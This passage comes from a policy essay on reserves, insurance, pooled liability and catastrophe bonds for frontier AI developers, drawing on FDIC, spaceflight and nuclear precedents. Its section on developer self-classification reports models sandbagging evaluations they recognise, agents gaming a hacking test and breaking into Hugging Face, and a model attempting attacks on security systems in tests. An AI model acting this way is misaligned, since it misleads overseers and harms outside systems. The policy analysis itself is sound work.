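Secrecy would be another difficulty. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals. If such a report triggered a reserve, victims might not know the money existed, so the regulator would have to publish the size of the reserve and who may claim on it, even if the technical details stayed secret.

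### When developers classify their own models

SB 53 lets large developers set their own capability thresholds. Each must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses them, and may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is tolerable when a threshold leads only to safeguards and disclosure. But if a reserve depended on the developer's own definition of "Critical", the developer could reduce the reserve by rewriting that definition.

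Suppose the reserve is $2 billion for a High model and $10 billion for a Critical one. The Critical label would then cost the developer $640 million more a year, and putting off the decisive test for six months would save $320 million. The developer could do this without lying, by giving its evaluators less time, choosing easier targets or stopping testing while the results were still ambiguous. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time, and a cautious reading of ambiguous results would often qualify.

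OpenAI's conduct in August is some evidence against cynicism about how developers classify their models. It announced its doubts about Astra early and delayed parts of the model's development and release, which must have been expensive. But the "Critical" label also signals to customers that a model is extremely capable, so it has commercial value. Nobody has yet seen how a developer classifies its models when the label alone costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

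Even an honest developer could get the answer wrong, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Mehta cites 2024 research in which models chose to do worse on evaluations they recognised, a behaviour called *sandbagging*. The events of 2026 also suggest that models respond to how they think a test works. OpenAI's agents reasoned about how the hacking test would be marked, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Anthropic's models mistook real companies' systems for part of an exercise.

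This makes reassuring results harder to interpret. After the break-in, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved at Hugging Face, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried, which may mean that it is better behaved, as OpenAI believes, but a model that recognised the test would produce the same result. A regulator should therefore be slower to cut a reserve because of good behaviour in tests than to raise it because of bad behaviour outside them.

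### Could outsiders decide?

California currently lets developers assess their own risks while the government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends this approach because the companies hold much of the expertise and the government needs better evidence before it writes stricter rules. It also concludes that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate. The argument for this approach is persuasive for a disclosure law. With a reserve, however, the company that has to pay should not make the final decision, because a mistaken classification could leave victims billions of dollars short.

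Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits by independent experts with access to confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance, of which the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The group recommends the second-lowest level for the most advanced developers in the near term, although it still relies partly on what the company tells its auditors. Several members of the group work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in expanding the field, but they are frank about its limits.

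Evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier models. Evaluators usually depend on the developer for access, which gives them a reason to soften bad findings. When the developer also pays, auditing can turn into rubber-stamping. Insurers, a regulator or an industry levy could fund the audits instead, though there is little evidence yet on which works best.

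The levy looks affordable. Employing 200 evaluators at $500,000 each would cost the regulator $100 million a year, the same as the carrying cost of a $1.25 billion reserve. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because the developers want to hire the same people.

An evaluator's access matters as much as its independence. The three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. An evaluator who decides whether a company owes $2 billion or $10 billion would need at least that much access. The decision should also expire when the developer substantially changes the model.

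### Presuming the worst until the tests are done

A law could place a new model in the higher class until an independent evaluation shows that it belongs in the lower one. The developer would then gain nothing by delaying the tests and would want them finished as soon as possible. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it tightened its controls on Astra before it finished testing.

A false alarm need not be very expensive. OpenAI took 25 days to move from doubt to a decision on Astra, and holding an extra $8 billion for that long would cost about $44 million. Raising $8 billion at a few days' notice would be much harder, so the law should allow a temporary bank guarantee instead.

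The presumption would be harsher on a small laboratory. If it had to wait six months for one of the few evaluators, it might run out of money before it could prove its model harmless. Presuming the worst about every new model would therefore be a mistake. The regulator could limit the presumption to models that cross a compute threshold or do about as well in early tests as a model already in the higher class. Brundage and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable regulators could quickly exempt companies that a threshold had caught by mistake.

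The regulator's power must also be limited. Mehta warns that an agency with this much power could punish a developer that was out of political favour, and recommends court review and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. Requiring a judge's approval for every reserve would probably be too slow. Instead, the developer could pay first and appeal afterwards, since a court can order the money returned with interest.

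### A sharp cut-off or a sliding scale?

With a sharp cut-off, a small difference in training compute can greatly change a developer's costs. Suppose a developer must hold no reserve below 10^26 training operations and $5 billion above that line. A company just over it could save $400 million a year by cutting its training by 1%. If the reserve instead rose steadily from zero at 10^26 to $5 billion at twice that amount, the same cut would save only $4 million a year, and few companies would weaken a flagship model for that. Small measurement errors would also matter much less.

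Dangerous abilities don't always grow steadily, though. A model that can complete nine of the ten steps in an attack may cause no damage, but learning the tenth may make it a serious threat. A sliding scale would require almost the full reserve before the model was dangerous, or too little once it was. Reserves based on capability probably need a few broad classes, with smaller increases between them than the jump from $2 billion to $10 billion. Compute and the number of users suit a sliding scale better, because a regulator can measure both.

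Mehta worries that if a burden begins suddenly at a known milestone, developers may race to pass it before the rule takes effect, or hide how close they are. The proposed remedy sets the basic level of control using measurements from a recent period of several weeks to a few quarters, and tightens controls immediately if a model crosses a danger threshold announced in advance.

If the hybrid were applied to reserves, they would rise quickly and fall slowly. Suppose Halden's reserve follows its average score over the past six months and stands at $2 billion. When its new model breaks into a well-defended practice network, the reserve rises to $5 billion at once. If Halden then disconnects the model from most of its users, the average falls only gradually, so a brief disconnection would do little to reduce the reserve. Because the danger threshold would still be a cut-off, Halden would still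 have a reason to avoid the test that reveals its model has crossed it. An outside evaluator would therefore have to choose the test date.

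## How do exemptions for new activity work, and what do they let through?

Halden owed nothing while testing its model because the rule in that example exempted in-house testing. An exemption can make a well-chosen trigger ineffective, since an exempt developer sets nothing aside however dangerous its model is. Lawmakers usually have a decent reason for each kind of exemption, but each kind can leave some losses uncovered.

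| What the rule exempts | Usual reason | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| New or small firms | The full charge could keep them out of the market | Accidents at the firms least able to pay |
| New products, for a fixed period | Nobody knows yet what losses to expect | Accidents in the months when the developer knows least about the product |
| Research and testing | Experiments reveal dangers | Accidents during experiments |
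| Everyone, during a phase-in | Firms need time to raise the money | Accidents before the reserve is full |
| Activity that began before the rule | Owners made their plans under the old rules | Harm from old products that stay in use because they are exempt |

The last row describes *grandfathering*, which applies a rule only to new activity. The European Union's rule on minimum cover for bad loans, for example, exempts loans that banks made before the rule existed. American air-pollution law has long held new power stations to stricter standards than existing ones, which gives owners a reason to keep repairing an old plant instead of replacing it.

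A reserve that applied only to future models would give AI developers a similar reason to keep updating an old model instead of releasing a new one. If holding a reserve costs 8% of its value a year, avoiding a $1 billion reserve would save $80 million a year. After enough updates, the old model could be as capable as the new one would have been.

### The years when most American banks paid nothing

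The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protects customers of failed American banks with a fund that the banking industry pays for. It judges the fund's size by its *reserve ratio*, the fund's balance divided by the deposits it insures. From 1993, after a wave of failures, banks paid at least 23 cents a year per $100 of deposits to rebuild the fund to a target ratio of 1.25%.

Once the fund had reached its target, Congress barred the FDIC from charging any bank that had plenty of capital and good supervisory ratings. As a result, more than 95% of banks paid nothing for almost ten years, according to Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*.

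New banks gained the most from the law, though it did not single them out, because they got free insurance from a fund that older banks had paid to rebuild. The FDIC's *Keeping the Promise* (2001) counted more than 900 banks founded in the previous five years that had never paid a premium. By 2005 there were more than 1,100 such banks, with $262 billion of deposits.

Established companies could also bring in new deposits without paying. At the end of 2000, the FDIC's two funds together held $42 billion against $3,055 billion of insured deposits, a ratio of 1.37%. Around that time, BankersOnline reported that Merrill Lynch had moved more than $48 billion into insured accounts in nine months. The FDIC would have needed about $660 million more to keep the ratio steady with those deposits added, but it could not charge a healthy bank for them.

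Lawmakers often spare newcomers because nobody knows what losses they will cause, but the FDIC had data showing that new banks caused high losses. Judging by losses from 1985 to 1999, a bank in its first five years should have paid a premium of more than 20 cents per $100 of deposits, while the fair premium for the safest of the FDIC's nine risk classes was 3.7 cents. The agency still used 6 cents for new banks in its example of a reformed system, because it did not want to deter too many of them from opening.

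AI developers have no comparable loss record, so any charge is uncertain. But exempting them is also a guess, because it assumes their losses will be zero, which is unlikely.

In February 2006 Congress passed a law that let the FDIC charge every bank again. From 2007 nearly all banks owed between five and seven cents per $100 of deposits. The law also gave about $4.7 billion of credits to banks that had helped rebuild the fund in the 1990s. This was fair to the older banks, and FDIC staff expected newer and fast-growing banks to bear most of the early cost. But most banks could use credits for their first payments, so the fund received little cash. According to *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the financial crisis, the reserve ratio rose only from 1.21% to 1.22% during 2007. It had been 1.33% at the end of 1996.

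Twenty-five banks failed in 2008 and 140 in 2009. The fund fell from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to $17.3 billion at the end of the year. By the end of 2009 it was $20.9 billion below zero, according to the FDIC's *2009 Annual Report*. The agency had raised premiums by 7 cents per $100 at the start of 2009 and collected a special charge of $5.5 billion in September, but the fund still went negative.

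The FDIC then made banks prepay their estimated premiums for the last quarter of 2009 and the next three years. The FDIC's *Prepaid Assessments* (2009) set the collection date at 30 December. The prepayments brought in $45.7 billion in cash, but the fund's balance stayed negative because the money was for future years.

Banks therefore paid nothing in the good years and a great deal in one of the worst. Soon after premiums were cut, Shaffer had written in *Deposit Insurance Pricing* that the cut was an overreaction, as the very high premiums before it had been.

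The exemption explains only part of the shortfall. If the reserve ratio had stayed at its 1996 level, the fund would have held about $6 billion more in March 2008. If the exempt banks had paid the premiums in the FDIC's 2001 example, they would have contributed roughly $1.2 billion a year, or $12 billion over ten years before interest. The fund lost $73 billion in 2008 and 2009, so in either case it would probably still have gone below zero, though not by as much.

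The FDIC protected insured depositors throughout the crisis. It could also borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury, and temporarily up to $500 billion, but chose not to. People harmed by an exempt AI developer would have no such backing. If each developer had its own trust, exempting one would not deplete a shared fund, but its victims would have no trust to claim on.

### Spaceflight's learning period

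In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from writing most rules to protect people on board commercial spacecraft. GAO says Congress wanted to limit the regulatory burden on an emerging industry. The ban is called the *learning period* because it is meant to give companies time to gain experience before the FAA regulates them.

Congress originally set the ban to last eight years but has extended it repeatedly. When GAO reported, the ban was due to expire on 8 March 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2024) recorded a later extension from 11 May 2024 to 1 January 2025. The expiry date is now 1 January 2028, according to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, so the ban will have lasted 23 years even if Congress does not extend it again. *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, from the advocacy group Alliance for Space Development, asks for at least eight more years.

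One problem with the learning period is that years passed with few flights to learn from. GAO counted only six commercial space operations with people on board from 2018 to 2020, but 32 from 2021 to 2023. Ending the period after a certain number of flights would have suited its purpose better. In 2017 the FAA proposed indicators for judging whether it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework, but the law still ends the period on a set date.

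The safety record of commercial human spaceflight is good so far. By May 2025, no commercial mission had killed a passenger, a government astronaut or a member of the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. But a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed a crew member in 2014. There have been too few flights to tell whether rules would have made them safer.

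The exemption also covers only people who have agreed to board a spacecraft after learning about the risks. Companies must still satisfy the FAA that a launch will not endanger outsiders, and prove that they could pay for any damage outsiders suffer. A hospital's patients have not agreed to help an AI developer gain experience, so the spaceflight example supports requiring some cover from the developer's first day in business, even if regulators wait before writing detailed safety rules.

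### An exemption that never runs out

AI developers replace their products far more often than spacecraft makers do. Suppose Halden releases a new main model every four months, and the rule exempts each model for its first twelve months. By the time a model's exemption ends, most customers have moved to newer models, which are also exempt, so Halden never has to hold a reserve for the model most people use.

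If Halden earns $6 billion a year and 5% of that comes from models more than a year old, a 10% reserve that exempts newer models would be only $30 million. If the rule instead exempted the whole company only once, for twelve months starting with its first model, the reserve would be $600 million from the second year on.

An exemption for each model also encourages developers to release models quickly. A developer that spent longer testing and released only one model every two years would have to hold a full reserve in the second year, while a rival that released three models a year would hold almost nothing.

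The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a new model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that developers can make models by adjusting or combining existing ones, or by connecting them to other software. A strict definition would treat every small change as a new model, while a looser one could miss changes that make a model much more dangerous. A developer would want even a minor update to count as new under a new-model exemption, but would argue under grandfathering that a major update was still the old model.

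One proposal is to regulate the company rather than each model, so that regulators don't have to decide where one model ends and another begins. It was mainly meant for safety and disclosure rules, but the case for it is stronger with a reserve, because the definition of a model could change the amount a company must set aside by hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator could recalculate Halden's reserve every quarter for all the models it runs, whatever Halden calls them.

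When an established developer launches something quite different, such as a narrow model for designing batteries, the regulator can put it in a class with a small reserve if it is much safer than the developer's other models. The new product then does not need an exemption just for being new, so a limit of one exemption per company need not be harsh on the developer.

### Should tests be free?

The case for exempting tests is stronger, because developers use them to find out what a new model can do. If each test of a dangerous ability added $10 million to a developer's reserve, the developer would run fewer of them.

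But tests can hurt outsiders. A blanket exemption for testing would have covered the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which happened during evaluations. Limiting the exemption to tests that are meant to be isolated would still have covered OpenAI's, because OpenAI had intended its test environment to be isolated. The exemption would have to depend on whether the model actually stayed inside the test environment. A developer could then lose it only after the model had got out, which would be too late to collect money for the first victim.

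An exemption for "research" could be broader still. Mehta's Model X is a research agent, but about 400 researchers already use it. If the exemption covered all research, a developer could use such a model for years without a reserve. A test should have a stated question and an end date, and a model that does useful work for the company during the test should count as in use.

A flat bond would be better than a full exemption. Suppose a developer had to post a $50 million bond before it could test models that act on their own. Carrying the bond would cost $4 million a year however many tests the developer ran, so once posted, the bond would give it no financial reason to skip a test. California already uses a flat sum for self-driving cars.

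A university laboratory testing a weak model might be unable to pay $4 million a year, so its bond would need to be smaller. The regulator could base the bond's size on the computing power used to train the model. A laboratory studying a model much less capable than those already on sale might owe nothing.

### Small companies and the firms downstream

Revenue cut-offs, such as the $500 million in California's SB 53, are popular because they protect start-ups and are easy to check. They also save the regulator from inspecting hundreds of companies. But companies with few assets are the least able to pay for the harm they cause, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. A revenue cut-off for a reserve requirement would therefore exempt some of the companies whose victims most need a reserve.

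Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the cut-off on research spending. Their sample law would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Like the research test in Anthropic's proposal, this would cover a laboratory with no customers. Including planned spending avoids the delay in SB 53's revenue test. A company could understate its plans, but orders for $1 billion of computing would be hard to hide.

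Spending is still an imperfect measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that very dangerous abilities could one day spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. Leaving such models out of a disclosure law may be acceptable for now. A reserve requirement could cover them with a separate rule requiring any company, however small, to post at least a modest bond before selling a model that had crossed a capability threshold.

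A developer might try to avoid a cut-off by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan list ways American law already deals with this. Courts can hold owners responsible for a sham company's debts, bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related firms, and both labour and banking law can treat companies under common control as one. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. That seems right for a developer that splits itself into three subsidiaries, but it is less clear for a large developer that pays an independent laboratory to train a model and then becomes its only customer, because the two might not be under common control. The rule could cover such arrangements by also counting research that a company pays others to do.

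The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, which imposes liability rather than a reserve, has a different kind of exemption, for businesses that use a frontier model, build products on it, resell it or rent out the computers it runs on. These firms remain liable under other laws. The same approach would make sense for a reserve. If Halden, its cloud provider and the hospital group each had to set aside money for the same accident, the total carrying cost could triple without tripling the victims' protection.

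The drawback of such an exemption is that it applies regardless of what the downstream firm does. An integrator that gives an agent power to delete a hospital's records may have contributed more to the accident than the model's developer did. A start-up could also download a frontier model and remove its safeguards. The Act would not treat the start-up as a frontier developer unless it had itself carried out a training run above 10^26 operations. The original developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable harm, but only for five years after releasing the weights. After that, victims would have to rely on other laws, even if the model was still in use.

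The Act also exempts accredited universities, but this exemption has less effect than it appears to. It does not apply to a university that is a frontier developer of the model that caused the harm, and a university that only ran someone else's model would be exempt anyway, like any other user. This result is sensible because being trained by a university does not make a model safer.

Mehta suggests helping smaller developers with the cost of compliance, including through grants for universities and non-profits. For a reserve, a grant has a clear advantage over an exemption. A $20 million bond would cost a university about $1.6 million a year to carry. If the government paid that, the university could continue its research and anyone harmed could still claim on the bond.

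### Narrower exemptions

We can use Halden's hospital accident to compare several designs. Suppose Halden is in its first year of business and its model brings in $2 billion, so the full reserve is $200 million. To keep the comparison simple, the reserve is due at launch instead of in instalments. The accident in August leads to $90 million of claims. A year later, Halden's newest model causes an identical accident. By then Halden has topped up any reserve the rule requires, and its revenue has not changed.

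| Design | Paid from the reserve after the first accident | Paid after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Each model exempt for twelve months | $0 | $0 |
| Company exempt once, for its first twelve months | $0 | $90 million |
| Models exempt until the company has an accident | $0 | $90 million |
| Flat bond of $20 million for each new model, in place of the full reserve | $20 million | $20 million |
| First $500 million of yearly revenue exempt | $90 million | $90 million |
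| No exemption | $90 million | $90 million |

Exempting the first $500 million of revenue works best here because it is similar to a tax allowance. Halden pays 10% only on the remaining $1.5 billion, so its reserve is $150 million, which is enough for both accidents. A company with revenue of $501 million would have to reserve only $100,000, compared with about $50 million under a sharp cut-off. Splitting the company to gain a second allowance would reduce its reserve by at most $50 million and save $4 million a year, which may not be worth the trouble. If the regulator also counted affiliates together, the company would gain nothing by splitting.

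An allowance alone would let a company with $300 million of revenue hold no reserve. It would also exempt a free model with millions of users. Adding a flat $20 million bond would cover both cases at fairly low cost. The bond would not pay for an accident like the one at the hospitals, but it would give victims some compensation and require an outside guarantor to review the company before it started selling. The FDIC relied on a similar check when it initially treated new banks as well capitalised, because regulators had already examined their applications.

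Ending an exemption after an accident also has a precedent in spaceflight. The Alliance for Space Development points out that the learning period has always been only a partial ban on rules, because the FAA may still write them after a serious or fatal injury in flight. A similar rule for AI would do nothing for the first victims, and a company might hide a near miss to keep its exemption. But it would be a useful addition to an allowance or a bond, because a company whose model has already broken into a hospital's systems can no longer argue that there is no record of harm to go on.

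Another advantage of the allowance over a fixed period is that it phases out as a company grows. Congress had to choose a new date each time the spaceflight ban was about to end, and companies that benefited had a strong incentive to ask for more time. A developer that outgrew a $500 million allowance would start paying without a legislative vote.

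## Could the money be pooled across developers or raised from investors?

If every developer holds its own reserve, the victims of an accident can claim only on the reserve of the developer responsible. If five developers each held $10 billion in trust, those victims could claim $10 billion of the $50 billion total. A pool would let them claim on the rest. Most proposals for pooling in AI borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on compensation for accidents at nuclear power stations.

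### How American reactors share the bill

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and enforces the Act. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each site must first buy $500 million of private insurance to cover harm to the public. Only one pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells this insurance. The average site paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025.

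If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 nuclear reactors in the scheme owe a retrospective premium, whichever reactor had the accident. The premium is up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion across all of them. If that isn't enough, a court can add a 5% surcharge, which brings the total, including the first $500 million, to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), Congress would then have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

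The Act also limits the owners' premiums to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The limit stops one company's accident from bankrupting the others, but it makes victims wait for compensation.

The most expensive accident under the Act so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available and quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Some families later returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 people and families. They paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

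No American reactor accident has cost the public more than the first layer of insurance could pay. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence for compulsory insurance, but nobody knows how well the retrospective premiums would work.

Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums and need only between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's capacity and how many people live nearby. The federal government pays for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. These rules may change. According to the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026), a licensing rule for very small reactors that the NRC planned for 2026 also covers financial protection.

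The cut-off applies to each reactor rather than to the whole plant. NuScale has designed a 462-megawatt plant with six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. A single policy of at most $74 million would cover the plant, and its owner would owe nothing after an accident elsewhere, while the owner of one 120-megawatt reactor could owe $165.9 million. An AI law that measured each model separately could have the same flaw, because a developer could run many models that each fell just below the cut-off.

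### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap on liability subsidises nuclear power, because owners don't pay for the risk of damage above the cap. Damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, for example, has passed $90 billion. The nuclear industry still considers the cap essential for building new reactors. Supporters of the Act reply that it gives victims a secure source of money, probably sooner than an ordinary lawsuit would.

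Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives another defence of caps, based on the judgment-proof problem. If an owner would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, victims are better off with $16.3 billion that the industry must pay than with an unlimited claim against that owner.

That answer works well for a small owner but is much weaker for an AI developer that investors value at $1 trillion. A $16.3 billion cap would excuse such a developer from most of a $200 billion loss that it might have been able to pay. Trout would set the cap for AI well above what the developer could be expected to pay. He thinks raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make developers scale back their work rather than take more care.

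The Act also charges the owner at fault very little extra. After a large accident, that owner owes the same retrospective premium per reactor as everyone else, about 1% of the total. But the owner also loses a valuable reactor, which is a strong reason to be careful. An AI developer might have a fixed model back on sale within weeks, so an AI scheme would need to charge the developer at fault much more than the others.

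### Insurance that developers would have to buy

Trout's proposal for AI is closely based on the nuclear scheme. It would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable for them up to the cap and would have to insure that liability, and nobody else could be sued. Making one company responsible reduces litigation and keeps premiums down, because insurers don't have to cover several companies for the same accident. But a business that used the model carelessly would pay nothing.

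Trout expects that insurers would have to pool their capital to offer so much cover, leaving developers with a single insurer. That insurer would have a reason to pay for safety research because no competitor could benefit from it. Monopolies are usually bad for customers, so Trout suggests regulating the insurer's premiums or letting the developers own it jointly as a mutual.

Nuclear power offers some evidence for this. Companies that insure their plants through the industry's own mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute reported the problems to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive lost his job. But many of those companies sold electricity in separate regions. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would be much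 more reluctant to let a body run by their rivals inspect their models.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) also argues for compulsory insurance, but mainly to replace auditors that developers choose and pay. Such an auditor loses business if it is too strict, while an insurer that is too lenient has to pay claims. Weil points out that American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment.

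Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers are solvent. Insurers would set each premium using the computing power behind a developer's models, the results of safety tests and how widely customers use the models. They would charge more when a model was hard to evaluate. A policy would cover the whole company for a year, which avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would prompt the insurer to reassess the policy.

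Weil limits the requirement to losses that private capital can pay. Premiums would not reflect losses above a policy's limit, but he argues that insurance would still make catastrophes less likely, since the same precautions prevent both small and large accidents. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, involved weakened safeguards and a failure to contain the agents, which could also lead to a far worse accident. His argument seems right for agents that escape control. It is less convincing for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because insurers might have no smaller accidents to learn from.

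The more immediate problem is that insurers currently sell very little cover to frontier developers. If the law required $5 billion of cover and a developer could find only $300 million, the law would work as a ban. Weil thinks the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford its premium. That is true if the premium is high because the developer is dangerous, but the developer may instead be unable to find an insurer with enough capital.

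Weil answers that insurers covered reactors from 1957 even though none had ever melted down. But Congress capped the industry's liability in the same Act, which made the risk much easier to insure. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), many of whom work in insurance, forecast that businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. But the group expects the worst accidents involving frontier models to need other arrangements, possibly including a mutual for developers.

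Compulsory insurance also depends on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* that insurance probably won't work without it. Insurers will rarely have to pay if courts rarely hold developers responsible.

### Sending the bill to the other developers

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. This scheme needs no insurers. Similarly, when an insurance company fails, American states already make the remaining insurers contribute towards its customers' claims.

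Each developer's share would depend on how risky the developer is. Friedman suggests a formula that uses the developer's computing power, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in its models and its revenue from AI. He says that safer developers would owe less, but these figures mostly measure a developer's size, so the formula would also have to include audited safeguards.

Suppose Halden and four other developers, A, B, C and D, belong to the scheme. Halden causes $50 billion of damage and can pay only $10 billion. Under the formula, A owes 40% of the remaining $40 billion ($16 billion), B 30% ($12 billion), C 20% ($8 billion) and D 10% ($4 billion), and the victims are paid in full.

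This works only if the other four can pay. The accident might lead governments to suspend similar models, or frighten customers and investors away from all AI companies. If C could then raise only $5 billion and D nothing, the payments would fall $7 billion short. If A and B covered the shortfall in the same proportions, A's bill would rise to $20 billion and B's to $15 billion while both were also losing customers, which could bankrupt them too.

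This problem would be much worse than in nuclear power because the pool would have so few members. Four developers paying $158 million each, the most a reactor owes before the surcharge, would raise only $632 million. Spreading the payments over several years would help the developers survive. At the same pace as the nuclear scheme, they would pay about $6.3 billion a year. The government could advance victims the rest in the meantime, but it would lose money if a developer failed before repaying it.

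Developers may also use similar methods, so the same flaw could cause accidents at several of them at once, and each would then need help from the others. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw at even one of them could do damage in many places.

But with so few members, each has a strong reason to watch the others. If Halden has a 1% chance each year of causing this accident, A's expected bill is $160 million a year. Monitoring that halved the chance would save A $80 million a year, so A would gain even if it paid the entire $60 million cost of Halden's monitoring. In the nuclear scheme, the same improvement at one plant would save the owner of another reactor only about $800,000 a year.

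Friedman hopes developers would respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on outside audits or forming a mutual, as many large American law firms have done. This could conflict with competition law, because developers that inspect each other would learn about unreleased models and could use a safety agreement to delay a rival's product. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption should be narrow, so that it allows developers to share the results of a containment test but not to agree on prices. An independent body could inspect the models so that rivals never see the details.

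Developers may also be less careful if others pay for their accidents. Friedman's main answer is to charge the others only after the developer at fault has run out of money. Halden would still lose its whole $10 billion, so it would be as careful as without the scheme, though not careful enough for a $50 billion accident. The scheme could make Halden more careful only if the other four developers put pressure on it.

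He also considers charging the others earlier, because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology might go to a less responsible company. The others' payments could then be loans that the developer at fault must repay. This could save a valuable company, but a regulator with the power to rescue developers would face heavy pressure to use it, so a fixed rule seems safer.

### Would separate reserves be better?

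The table compares four ways to prepare for Halden's $50 billion accident. The carrying cost is 8% of the money set aside. The last column assumes that the other four developers can't raise more money after the accident.

| Arrangement | Set aside beforehand | Carrying cost per year | Victims receive if the others can pay | Victims receive if the others can raise no new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
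| Five separate reserves of $10 billion | $50 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Shared residual liability without reserves | $0 | $0 | $50 billion | Up to $10 billion |
| Separate reserves that also guarantee each developer's share | $50 billion | $4 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| One common fund, with $10 billion from each | $50 billion | $4 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |

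Shared liability is by far the cheapest option, but victims could collect only what the developers could pay after the accident. In the worst case, victims might not even get all of Halden's $10 billion, because without a trust they would have to share it with Halden's other creditors.

Separate reserves are expensive and leave four-fifths of the money untouched. Letting victims also claim on the other developers' reserves raises their guaranteed payment from $10 billion to $42 billion at no extra carrying cost. A and B would each use up their $10 billion, while C would pay $8 billion and D $4 billion. But A's and B's own victims would then have no protection until those reserves were refilled.

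A common fund pays the most in a crisis, and it could be much cheaper for smaller accidents. If no accident cost more than $10 billion and only one happened at a time, a fund with $2 billion from each of five developers would pay as much as five separate reserves of $10 billion each. The total carrying cost would be $800 million a year instead of $4 billion. But if Halden caused a $10 billion accident, it would lose only its $2 billion contribution, so it would have less reason to be careful. The rule could fix this by requiring Halden to repay the fund.

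On these figures, reserves that also guarantee a share of other developers' losses look like the best compromise, because they keep each developer's own money at stake and don't rely entirely on raising cash after a disaster. They would still be expensive, so the required amounts might have to be well below $10 billion.

### Raising the money from investors

A *catastrophe bond* lets investors put up the money instead. Insurers use these bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors pay cash into a separate company, which invests it in safe assets. They receive regular interest, and they get their cash back at the end of the bond's term unless a defined disaster happens first. If it does, some or all of the cash pays for the damage.

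AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers and suggests that regulators could make them compulsory. It assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want several times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could together get $350 million to $500 million of cover.

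At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $50 million to $70 million a year, while the average nuclear site pays $1.5 million for the same amount. Nuclear insurers have decades of experience, though, and a large nuclear claim is probably much less likely.

The price looks more reasonable when compared with that of a reserve. Keeping $10 billion in trust costs a developer $800 million a year, plus an expected loss of $200 million if there is a 2% chance each year of losing it all. A bond of the same size would cost between $1 billion and $1.4 billion. A developer short of cash might prefer the bond because it wouldn't have to set aside $10 billion first. But nobody is likely to sell an AI bond that large soon. AI Frontiers hopes that the whole market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, and its starting figure of $500 million would cover only 1% of the losses from Halden's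 accident.

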